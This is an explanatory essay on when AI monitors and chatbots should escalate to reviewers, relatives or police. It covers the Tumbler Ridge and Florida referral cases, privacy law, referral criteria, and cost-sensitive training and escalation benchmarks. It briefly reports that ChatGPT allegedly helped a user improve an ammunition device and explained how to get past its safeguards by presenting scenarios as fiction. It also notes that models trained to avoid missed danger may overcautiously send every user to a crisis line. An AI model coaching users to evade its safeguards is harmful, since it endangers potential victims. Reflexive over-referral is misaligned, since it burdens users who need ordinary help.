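
A therapist sees dozens of patients, while AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users (Fortune, 2026). Suppose that smart speakers listened for signs of child abuse in 20 million homes and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month. If every flag became a referral, child protection agencies would receive 2.4 million false referrals a year, more than half the total number they receive now. Staff sorting through them would have less time for a report from a teacher who saw bruises on a student.

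Human review would remove many of these, but a reviewer has only a short recording and has never met the family. A therapist can ask what the patient meant, arrange another appointment and judge whether the danger has passed. The San Francisco clinicians could choose hospital treatment instead of a warning because they were already treating the patient. A home monitor has fewer options, so the same suspicion is more likely to lead to either an alert or no action at all.

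Therapists have reported that warning a third party helped treatment or made no difference when they discussed it with the patient first, but damaged treatment when they didn't. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact also tells the user first. Doing this would be dangerous in a home with abuse, because a smart speaker that announced suspected abuse to the household would alert the abuser. A monitor should also never reveal a child's disclosure to a parent suspected of the abuse.

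Professionals can lose their licence or go to jail for failing to report, which gives them a personal reason to report every slight suspicion. These penalties don't apply to software, so its makers could in principle set the threshold by weighing the benefit to the child against the harm to the family. But the company can be sued, and the monitor's records would make a missed case easier to prove. A log might show that the system had estimated a 12% chance of abuse a month before a child died, while a teacher's passing doubt would not be recorded.

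The wording of any legal duty would therefore affect how much companies monitor. If the duty covered only dangers that a company had actually identified, as Mosk wanted for therapists, companies would be safest not monitoring at all. If it covered everything the company should have noticed, the company might report almost every doubt or, as Fortune warns, monitor less to limit the dangers it could be held responsible for. Proposals to apply Tarasoff to AI companies, which Lawfare has discussed, face the same problem. One solution would be to copy California's safe harbour and protect companies that follow a published procedure with a tested threshold and human review, even when they miss a case.

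The people who handle alerts may already have a legal duty to report. In Texas, everyone must report suspected child abuse, so a reviewer who saw footage of a parent beating a child would probably have to report it personally. A nurse who received alerts about an older woman's repeated injuries might have to tell the authorities even if the woman had asked for privacy. A company that sends alerts to a nurse should therefore explain, before anyone agrees to the monitor, that the nurse may have to report what she learns to the authorities.

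For an adult who can make her own decisions, the company should be allowed but not required to report, so that she can confide in the monitor without automatically involving the authorities. Children need more protection, so the company should have to report if a reviewer sees or hears something specific, such as a beating or a child asking for help. An unusual pattern of crying or missed meals should not be enough to require a report.

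## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

American therapists have to follow state law when a patient threatens someone, but AI companies mostly write their own rules for reporting users. US law requires these companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find. It allows them to report a user who seems to be planning an attack, but doesn't require it.

### Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

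In June 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for conversations involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police. She then opened another. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

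OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If so, better detection would not have helped, because the software had flagged the danger and the reviewers had recognized it. Closing the account did little by itself, since nobody near her learned there was reason for concern.

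Anthropic did report a user in Florida. At 5:10 am on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman told its chatbot, Claude, that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Just after 1 am the next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. These details come from the arrest report, cited in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers alerted law enforcement, and deputies arrested her at home. She said she used AI like a "diary", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

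| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user wrote** | Conversations involving gun violence | A threat against a named sheriff's office, then a mention of a new gun |
| **Human review** | Yes; two reviewers allegedly wanted to contact the authorities | Yes |
| **What the company did** | Closed the account | Reported her to law enforcement |
| **What followed** | She killed eight people eight months later | An arrest and a felony charge |

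On the public evidence, Anthropic had much more information, with a target, a time and a weapon. But the arrest doesn't prove that she would have attacked anyone. She had threatened to act "right now" but was still typing 20 hours later. Anthropic has not commented on the case, so nobody outside the company can tell how quickly its reviewers acted.

Her conversation was at least the third to reach the police since August, according to Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026). In August, police arrested a Florida man after OpenAI told the FBI that he had typed detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend. This account comes from the OECD's AI-generated summary, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

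### How the companies' rules changed

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) traces how OpenAI loosened its rule for reporting users to the police. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it had already made its criteria more flexible. Under its public notice since April 2026, a threat can be imminent and credible even if the user never explicitly discusses the target, means or timing. The notice also replaced "may refer" with "we notify".

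Anthropic's rules are broader. Its terms of service let it report users to the police at its "sole discretion". Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows it to share data to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Neither document requires the harm to be imminent.

The change makes OpenAI less likely to miss someone like Van Rootselaar, but it also means reviewers must guess at plans a user has not described. Many people write about violence because they are angry or working on a novel, and they don't mention a target or a date either.

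### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. Witnesses had announced 30 of them in one week, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like the one the *Tarasoff* ruling gave therapists, because ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for some users. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss every case, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

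On 3 December, while that request was pending, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, except for advice on making weapons and explosives. The logs are due out on 8 December and could show how much the reviewers knew. Two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones* have already described some of the conversations. According to the articles, ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and suggested improvements. It also told her how to get past its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction.

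If those reports are accurate, comparing OpenAI to a therapist is too generous. The psychologist Tatiana Tarasoff's killer confided in tried to have him detained and did not help him with his equipment. A court could find OpenAI negligent because of what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar without deciding whether the company should have called the police.

Another lawsuit is closer to *Tarasoff* because the potential victims were easy to identify. A California woman says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a safety team reviewed the account the next day, including a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named people he was targeting, but that the company warned none of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

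### What US law allows companies to disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids email and messaging providers from disclosing what their customers write. But a provider may give the authorities messages that relate to an emergency if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay.

The Act has other exceptions, including one for messages that a provider came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime. A company that scans every conversation for threats would struggle to argue that it found a threat inadvertently, so the emergency exception matters most here.

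HIPAA's health privacy rules apply to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. The rules permit disclosing health information to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, and can be the police or the person in danger. HIPAA would normally cover a fall monitor that a hospital runs in a patient's home, but not a smart speaker that the patient bought.

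It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs secret, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. That ruling was about sealing court records and doesn't settle the question. If the Act doesn't apply, AI companies have more freedom to report their users, because the emergency exception limits only companies that the Act covers.

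Christakis, a legal scholar whom Cheon and colleagues cite, objects that lawmakers wrote these emergency rules for email. An email provider usually hears about an emergency from someone else, such as the police or a frightened recipient, whereas an AI company searches for emergencies itself and decides which ones to report. The public mostly can't find out its criteria, how many users it reports or how often it is wrong.

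### Eight criteria for a police referral

Cheon and colleagues use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to set out when a police referral is justified. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it to explain why people can object when someone passes on information that was never strictly secret. People share information in a particular setting and expect others to pass it on only in ways that fit that setting. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. The theory describes each transfer of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. If any of these changes, the new transfer needs its own justification.

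A police referral changes who uses a message and for what purpose. Someone writes to a chatbot to get an answer. Software then searches the message for signs of danger, a reviewer reads it, the police receive it, and a prosecutor may use it in court. Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to respond to the user, so any other use needs a justification. They present this as a value judgement, not as a finding about what users expect.

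| Criterion | Strength | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Required | The danger is to life or physical safety |
| 2. Imminence | Presumptive | The harm is about to happen |
| 3. Identifiable target | Presumptive | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk |
| 4. Judgement | Required | The decision rests on facts in the conversation, a person reviews it, and the company has published which kinds of fact count |
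| 5. Recipient | Recommended | Police receive only cases of danger to others, not self-harm |
| 6. Minimum information | Required | The company shares only what is necessary and publishes the types of information it shares |
| 7. Control over punishment | Recommended, for the state | The state separately controls whether the conversation itself can be grounds for punishment |
| 8. Notice | Required before, recommended after | Users can read the rules in advance and learn of a referral once the danger has passed |

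A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion needs a narrow exception the company has published in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

To set these strengths, Cheon and colleagues compared HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for therapists. All three require serious harm, some form of imminence, and a judgement made in good faith or grounded in facts. The researchers made imminence only presumptive, because a strict rule would miss a user who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date. They required human review, although none of the three laws does, because an arrest is hard to undo. The criteria therefore depend partly on the researchers' own values, as they acknowledge.

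In their examples, a company should not refer a user to the police for writing "I want to kill them" in anger, with no plan or weapon, but should refer someone who threatens to stab a particular person tonight. A user who has bought a gun for an attack without naming a place or date falls under the exception, if a reviewer confirms that the user intends the attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.

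If a user plans to kill their family and then themselves, Cheon and colleagues would tell the police about the danger to the family and a crisis service about the risk of suicide. That may be a mistake, because an officer who arrives without knowing that the user is suicidal could handle the visit badly and put everyone in danger.

The Florida messages seem to meet the criteria for severity, imminence, target and human review. The Tumbler Ridge case is less clear. The criteria would support a referral if the account that OpenAI closed in June 2025 contained concrete preparations for an attack, but probably not if it contained only violent fantasies.

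The seventh criterion matters greatly in the Florida case, where the user is charged for the messages themselves. The state's law covers written threats sent in a way that another person may view. The user was writing to software, and Anthropic's reviewers read her messages only because its monitoring system flagged them. A court may have to decide whether those reviewers count as an audience. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should approve any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, but that prosecutors could use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way.

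### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues then checked 27 public documents from six American companies against the criteria, leaving out the seventh because it concerns the state.

| Company | Harms that can lead to disclosure | Does a person decide? | Are the police named as a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk to others, but its privacy policy adds rights and property | Yes | Yes, for danger to others |
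| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Yes |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, harm to rights or property and other situations | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | Yes |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | No |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | No |

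None of the six companies disclosed which facts determine whether it reports a user to the police. None required an identifiable target before making a report. None promised to tell users afterwards that it had reported them, though five have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Only OpenAI had written that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, so users of the other five can't rule out that a message about suicide will lead to a police visit.

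OpenAI's rule may be broader than it looks. Its safety notice limits referrals to planned violence, but its privacy policy also lets it share data with governments to protect its rights and property. The researchers first treated the privacy policy as OpenAI's real rule, and under that reading no company limits referrals to imminent danger. They then decided that specific notices should take precedence and reassessed seven of their 48 ratings.

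All three evaluators were study authors who had written the criteria and followed the same guidelines. They agreed on 41 of the 48 ratings, which shows that they were consistent but not that outsiders would give the same ratings. The study also covers only what companies publish. A company may have internal rules that are more detailed than its public policy, or may not follow the policy it publishes.

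Companies have a reason to keep secret what triggers a report, since an attacker who knows that mentioning a date does so can leave the date out. But secrecy may not stop determined users, because the *Mother Jones* account suggests that ChatGPT explained how to disguise a plan as fiction. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish the kinds of fact that matter, such as a weapon or a target, but not how the detection software works. This would help someone who wants to talk about violent thoughts and needs to know whether it is safe.

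### A narrow duty to protect

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, law professor Lior (2026) proposes that courts should give AI companies a limited version of the therapists' duty. At first, the duty would apply only to conversations that a company's own software has flagged as dangerous. The company could fulfil it by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. Courts would work out the limits case by case.

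One advantage of a negligence standard is that courts already know how to apply it. They would ask whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product, which is difficult when even its makers can't fully explain its answers.

Lior would consider extending the duty to people who are a danger to themselves. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide after what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic relationship with Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to the lawsuit, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Google says Gemini gave him a crisis line several times. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that Gemini tried to end the conversation at one point, and he replied that it had misunderstood him. If Google's systems did flag his account 38 times, a person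 should have stepped in, whatever he told Gemini. But it would probably have been better to alert a friend or relative he had chosen, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does, than the police.

Lior also argues that a duty to warn may suit AI companies better than therapists, because companies owe their users less confidentiality. Cheon and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that people need strong protection because they tell chatbots private things while the company holds most of the information and power. Lior is probably right that weak privacy law makes a referral easier to defend in court, but it doesn't make the referral less harmful to a user who thought what she wrote was private.

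Lior raises several objections to her own proposal. A company's reviewers may be worse than therapists at predicting violence. Often nobody can tell who the potential victim is. A broad duty could also push companies to search more private conversations and give governments access to them. The Fourth Amendment limits only government searches, but those limits could also apply to companies if a law ordered them to search on the government's behalf. The federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. Lior's duty could work the same way, and she expects courts would not excuse a company that deliberately avoided looking.

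### Rare attacks and what the police do next

Planned attacks are far rarer than falls, so false alerts are an even bigger problem. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 900 million users are planning an attack (the 900 is an invented figure). If the software catches 90% of them over a year and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, reviewers would have to check about 900,000 harmless people and 810 dangerous ones. If the reviewers then dismiss 99% of the harmless cases and pass on 90% of the dangerous ones, the police would receive about 9,000 mistaken referrals and 729 correct ones, so only 7.5% of the referrals would be correct.

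That could still be worthwhile, depending on how the police respond. Suppose a polite but needless visit from an officer does 1 unit of harm, preventing an attack avoids 1,000 units, and the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about. A referral is then justified when the chance of an attack is above about 0.2%, so 7.5% is easily enough. If a mistaken referral usually leads to an arrest and a felony charge, and that does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 17%, and 7.5% is no longer enough.

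Once a company has sent a conversation to the police, officers and prosecutors decide how to respond. The threshold for reporting should be lower where the local police would send a trained negotiator than where they would make an arrest whenever they can. Companies could ask police forces how they handle such reports, and prefer reporting to specialist threat-assessment teams where these exist.

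In cases below the threshold, the company can still stop the chatbot from helping with weapons, ask the user what is going on, suggest a crisis service or restrict the account. It should also check whether banned users come back, as Van Rootselaar did. If two reviewers recommend a referral and a manager overrules them, as allegedly happened at OpenAI, the manager should have to record the reason. A second team should then look at the case again within days.

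### When a referral is wrong

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as child sexual abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police then obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, photos and location history, as the *New York Times* reported in 2022.

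The investigator decided that the father had committed no crime but couldn't reach him to say so, because he had lost his email and phone number along with his Google account. Google still refused to restore the account and said its reviewers had seen no sign of a medical problem in the pictures. Human review failed here because the reviewers had the photos but not the nurse's request. The father could have explained quickly, but nobody asked him before making the report.

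Asking the user first would be harder when they might be planning an attack, since a question could prompt them to hurry or delete evidence. But a company can at least let users appeal an account closure, and tell the police when it learns that a referral was wrong.

Reports of child abuse images also show the problems that arise when companies report in large numbers. American platforms send these reports to a national clearing house, which received more than 36 million in 2023 and passes them on to the police. Grossman and colleagues (2024) found that officers were overloaded and that many reports were of poor quality. Officers often couldn't tell which reports involved a child in current danger. When nobody at the company had looked at an image, the police sometimes needed a warrant to open it.

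Threat referrals are still rare by comparison, but a company that fears lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge may start reporting cases it would once have dismissed.

Police can be dangerous for people in a mental health crisis. Marks (2019) warned that software that scans social media for suicide risk can lead to confrontations with officers or unnecessary hospital stays. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, roughly a fifth of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. It is usually better to alert an ambulance service or a mobile crisis team unless the person is threatening someone else.

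### What would change with a home microphone

Unlike a chatbot, a microphone in a kitchen can pick up a visitor who has no account, has accepted no terms and may not know the device is there. In terms of contextual integrity, the visitor was talking to a friend and never sent the company anything, so software that searches the conversation for threats already changes how the information is used, before any reviewer or police officer hears it.

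Most of the people the microphone hears wouldn't get the advance notice that Cheon and colleagues require. The buyer can read a policy, but a plumber, a babysitter or a child's friend won't, and the buyer can't consent for them. US federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, but some states require everyone to agree. If two guests talk while the buyer is out of the room, nobody in the conversation has agreed.

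The amount of speech would also produce many false alarms. If microphones in 20 million homes each heard 2,000 sentences a day, and the software mistook only one sentence in ten million for a serious threat, it would raise 4,000 false alarms every day. Some would come from films, and others from moments like a teenager shouting "I'll kill you" at her brother during a video game.

But a microphone can also pick up an emergency while it is happening. If someone is screaming for help, the company has much less to predict, and it usually knows the address. The criteria for severity, human review and minimum information still make sense. The reviewer should hear only the seconds around the scream and, if the danger seems real, should call the emergency services straight away.

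A company that makes home microphones should therefore have one rule for speech addressed to the assistant and another for speech the device overhears. It could treat a threat deliberately spoken to the assistant like one typed into a chatbot, after checking who said it. It should not search conversations between people for signs of what they might do later. The device should monitor overheard speech only for an emergency in progress, without sending ordinary conversation to the company, and only if the household has turned this feature on. Guests should be able to see that it is listening and ask for it to be switched off.

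This rule would miss some planned attacks that people discuss at home. But if a company looked for them, families would lose the privacy of their conversations, and most families have no such plans.

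## How can an AI system be trained to escalate at the right time?

A home microphone that reacts to a scream but ignores an angry remark has to tell the two apart, choose a response and explain it to whoever gets the alert. Different software suits each task.

Most monitors estimate the risk with a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. Classifiers work well for falls and pulse readings, because the same signals recur in huge numbers and developers can check whether the estimated probabilities are right. A language model is better at interpreting conversations, where the same sentence may be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel.

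The monitor then has to act on the estimate. It can do nothing, ask the person a question, urge them to get help, send the case to human review or alert a recipient. It can make most of these choices using a table that rates how bad each outcome would be. Fixed rules should cover the choices that people don't want software to reconsider each time. One such rule is the requirement from Cheon and colleagues that a person check every police referral.

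*Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a fixed rule in software that analyses recorded therapy sessions for a supervisor. When the software's confidence is low, it flags the uncertainty and makes no recommendation. If a patient reveals suicidal thoughts or abuse, the session skips the queue and triggers an immediate alert. The rule is easy to explain, but it fails whenever the model misses either one. The developers' test set had only 22 sessions, too few to show how often that happens.

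Language models write clear messages, but they also add things that didn't happen, such as the nap in the summary of an afternoon the mother spent at the doctor's. It is safer to copy the time, place and sensor reading directly from the record and let the language model word the rest. A call to an ambulance service should use a fixed script.

### Training with unequal costs

Suppose a smart speaker detects slurred speech from a man who lives alone. He may have had a stroke, or he may be drunk, tired or not wearing his dentures. A classifier estimates an 8% probability of a stroke. The harm scores in the table are invented, with 100 representing a stroke that nobody notices until morning.

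| Action | Cost if he has had a stroke | Cost if he hasn't | Average cost at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Ask him to repeat a sentence | 60 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Urge him to call an ambulance | 35 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Send the recording to a nurse | 12 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Call an ambulance | 5 | 10 | 9.6 |

The objective is to find the policy, meaning the rule that links each observation to an action, with the lowest average cost over all cases. For a single case with probability p, that means choosing the action a with the smallest value of

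p × cost(a, stroke) + (1 − p) × cost(a, no stroke)

At a probability of 8%, the system should send the recording to the nurse. With the losses assumed here, it should do nothing below about 0.25%, ask him a question from 0.25% to 1.6%, urge him to call from 1.6% to 6%, send the recording to the nurse from 6% to 53%, and call an ambulance above 53%. This extends the threshold formula from two actions to five. If the nurse phones and he can't repeat a simple sentence, the probability might rise to 70%, and the system should then call an ambulance.

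The answer also depends on how busy the nurse is. If the review would take an hour, the harm from relying on it in a real stroke might rise from 12 to 40, and it would then be better to urge him to call an ambulance. But advice alone may achieve little. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a tool that flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence in the chatbot's answers. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not clearly change their behaviour. Slurred speech is far more serious than chatbot flattery, but a monitor that urges someone to get help should still check a few minutes later whether they have.

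Developers can use such costs in two ways. They can train the classifier to give accurate probabilities and apply the table afterwards, or they can put the costs into the training itself, which is called cost-sensitive training. A classifier learns by reducing a penalty for wrong estimates. If s is its output and y is 1 for a real emergency and 0 otherwise, a common penalty with unequal costs is

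−w × y × log(s) − (1 − y) × log(1 − s)

The weight w makes errors on real emergencies count for more. When w is 19, training pushes the output to 50% for a case with a 5% true probability of being an emergency, so a 50% cutoff works as a 5% threshold.

This suits a small device that makes a single yes-or-no decision, but the output is no longer a probability. A nurse who read "50% chance of a stroke" beside that case would be badly misled. A monitor with several possible recipients needs a different threshold for each, so its developers should usually keep the probabilities accurate and weigh how serious each kind of error is when they set the thresholds. They can then change those weights without retraining the model.

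### Which cases should go to a person?

The simplest method is abstention, in which the software passes on the cases it is least certain about. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes into account how well the person would do. In a basic version, the model passes on a case only if

expected cost of its own error > expected cost of the reviewer's error + cost of the reviewer's time

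Suppose a fall detector misjudges 30% of unclear bedroom scenes and 20% of unclear kitchen scenes. Reviewers misjudge 25% of the bedroom scenes, because they see only a shape under a duvet, but just 2% of the kitchen scenes. If we count a review as a tenth as bad as a mistake, only the kitchen scenes are worth sending to reviewers. Abstention would send the bedroom scenes first, because the detector misjudges more of them.

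Learning to defer requires records of cases that both the software and a reviewer judged, and for which the correct answer later became known. Few monitoring companies are likely to have many such records. Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their queue grows, so a deferral rule learned in a quiet month could fail in a busy one.

*ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington and the camera maker Wyze, tested a system that leaves uncertain cases to a person, using 1,203 videos from home cameras. Five language models that can process images described each video, reasoned about whether it was abnormal, and then reconsidered after reading experts' rules, for example that a young child outdoors alone is abnormal. The system calculated one uncertainty score from how much the models' descriptions and reasoning differed and how likely the models were to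 change their answers after reading the rules. It set aside the 5% of videos with the highest scores.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Accuracy on ambiguous videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with simple instructions | 65.0% | 51.8% | 43.7% |
| Full reasoning, 5% set aside at random | 81.6% | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| ALARM, most uncertain 5% set aside | 84.3% | 90.4% | 71.2% |

Choosing the uncertain videos instead of random ones helped, but most of the improvement over simple instructions came from the longer reasoning and the vote among five models. The scores cover only the videos the software kept. No reviewers took part, so the study's assumption that people would do better on the rest is untested.

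The results also look much less impressive for a real home. More than half of the test videos were abnormal, while most home videos are uneventful. The published accuracy and sensitivity imply that ALARM wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the normal videos. At that rate, a household that recorded 50 ordinary clips a day would get about 11 false alerts. The developers tuned the system for accuracy, which treats a missed emergency and a false alert as equally bad.

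To decide what share of cases to pass to human reviewers, Zhang and colleagues added the cost of labour to a measure of detection errors and chose the share with the lowest total. On a second dataset, of 432 wound photographs, the best share was about 30% when labour was cheap. A slight rise in labour cost cut it to 15%, and a further rise cut it to 5%. A company that misjudges this cost could end up with several times too many reviewers, or too few.

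Abstention can't replace the cost table, because a system can be confident in its prediction when the risk is still high. If a watch estimates a 2% chance of cardiac arrest, the chance that nothing is wrong is 98%, and an abstention rule might not escalate the case. But if a real alert does 1,000 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for alerting is about 0.1%, and 2% is 20 times that.

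### Do language models weigh the costs?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting cancelled hotel bookings and spotting toxic comments. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. The paper calls handing over "escalation", but it is closer to human review than to alerting a relative. If a mistake is R times as bad as taking up the person's time, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. For a mistake four times as bad, that threshold is 75%.

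Without any information about costs, the models handed over decisions at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Model size and family didn't predict this point. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. A company that replaces one language model with another could therefore change its effective alert threshold without intending to.

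Telling models how much mistakes count helped some more than others. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the right choice 62% of the time at first and 64% after the researchers told it that mistakes counted four times as much. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%.

Training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of a mistake, then compared it with the cost of a person's time. The model then made almost no errors at six different cost ratios, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But each test question stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to estimate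 the likelihood of an event such as a stroke, which a home monitor would also have to do.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested healthcare agents on 400 simulated episodes built from 40 handwritten scenarios. Each scenario came in versions with clean, missing, outdated or contradictory information, or with a risk that appeared late. The agents chose among four permitted actions, and the benchmark compared each choice with a reference answer, so it could count needless escalations as well as missed ones.

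The open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, did well on the clean versions but often failed to escalate when they should have. Some answered despite contradictions in the records, and others hedged without passing the case on. They handled outdated summaries much better than contradictions. Instructions to consider uncertainty could make their performance worse. Home monitors will constantly receive contradictory data, such as when a bed sensor detects a man asleep but the front door has just opened, so developers should test those cases separately.

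### Written principles and graded scenarios

When the right action depends on a dozen details of a conversation, a table of penalties for errors works poorly, so developers can instead write principles and train a language model to follow them. In a common version, the model responds to many scenarios, a second model grades the responses against the principles, and training makes the higher-graded responses more likely. If responses lose points only for missing danger, the model may learn to send every user to a crisis line.

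*SAFE-Teen* (2026) shows how to write scenarios that test whether a system escalates at the right time. Clinicians considered what chatbots should do in 72 situations, and 11 rounds of review produced 22 criteria. Each scenario has matched versions in which a simulated teenager does one thing differently, such as revealing more or turning down an offer of help. A grader can then see whether the chatbot responds to the detail that matters. For a fall monitor, a matched set might include a woman who answers clearly, one who slurs her words, one who doesn't answer, and one who answers clearly after her third fall that month.

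A rubric can also encourage one kind of error. VERA-MH, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, rates whether a chatbot detects suicide risk, asks about it when necessary, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and stays within the limits of AI. The worst failure on each of these sets its rating. If the user's messages give no sign of risk, the rating is "not relevant", so the rubric seems better at finding missed danger than needless alarm. Developers who use it in training should add harmless conversations about grief, song lyrics and crime novels, and penalise the model for treating them as emergencies. They also need to keep some scenarios out of training so that they can test the model on them.

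### Cases whose outcome nobody learns

All of these methods need examples with correct answers, and a company mostly learns the answers for cases it escalated. When a monitor alerts a neighbour to a woman's possible fall, he can check on her and the company can record whether she fell. When the monitor doesn't send an alert, nobody checks, and the company may record an ordinary evening even though she lay on the floor for ten minutes before getting up. Training on that record teaches the model that staying silent was correct.

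Reviewers' past decisions are a poor substitute for outcomes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted a model as correct if it matched a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, but did not check whether the borrower repaid it. If OpenAI had trained a model on its own referral decisions in 2025, the decision not to refer Jesse Van Rootselaar would have counted as correct until the shooting eight months later.

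Successful alerts cause the opposite error. Suppose a company sends alerts about 100 users at risk of suicide, 30 of them are about to attempt it, and friends prevent 25 of the attempts. The company would record only five attempts, so a model retrained on its records would estimate the risk at 5% instead of 30%. If the threshold for sending an alert were 10%, the model would stop sending alerts about such people. To avoid this, the company should record what the recipient found at the time, such as a plan and a stockpile of pills, separately from what happened later. Reviewers of footage from the Australian truck cameras similarly checked whether a driver's eyes had closed, regardless of whether he crashed.

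The best remedy for missing outcomes is to follow up a random sample of the cases in which the monitor raised no alert. If a company has 100,000 such cases in a month and calls 1,000 of the people, two unreported falls would suggest about 200 in total. With only two falls found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. The company can get a better estimate from the same number of calls by sampling more heavily from cases just below the alert threshold. If it follows up one in ten of those cases and one in 200 of the rest, each fall it finds counts as ten in the first group and 200 in the second.

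People should agree to such calls before the monitoring starts. Checking for missed suicide risk is harder in chat, because reviewing a random sample would mean reading private conversations that showed no sign of danger. This would break OpenAI's promise to Trusted Contact users that reviewers see a conversation only after a warning. OpenAI could ask for volunteers, but people with something to hide would be the least likely to agree.

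A company could learn even more by withholding some alerts at random and comparing the outcomes. This would be indefensible for a probable stroke or suicide attempt. It is easier to justify for slow problems, such as gradual weight loss, when the estimated risk is close to the threshold and nobody knows whether an alert would help. Participants would have to consent, and an independent panel should be able to stop the trial. The company could instead compare two kinds of help, such as a message and a phone call, so that everyone gets one of them.

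### When a model contacts outsiders on its own

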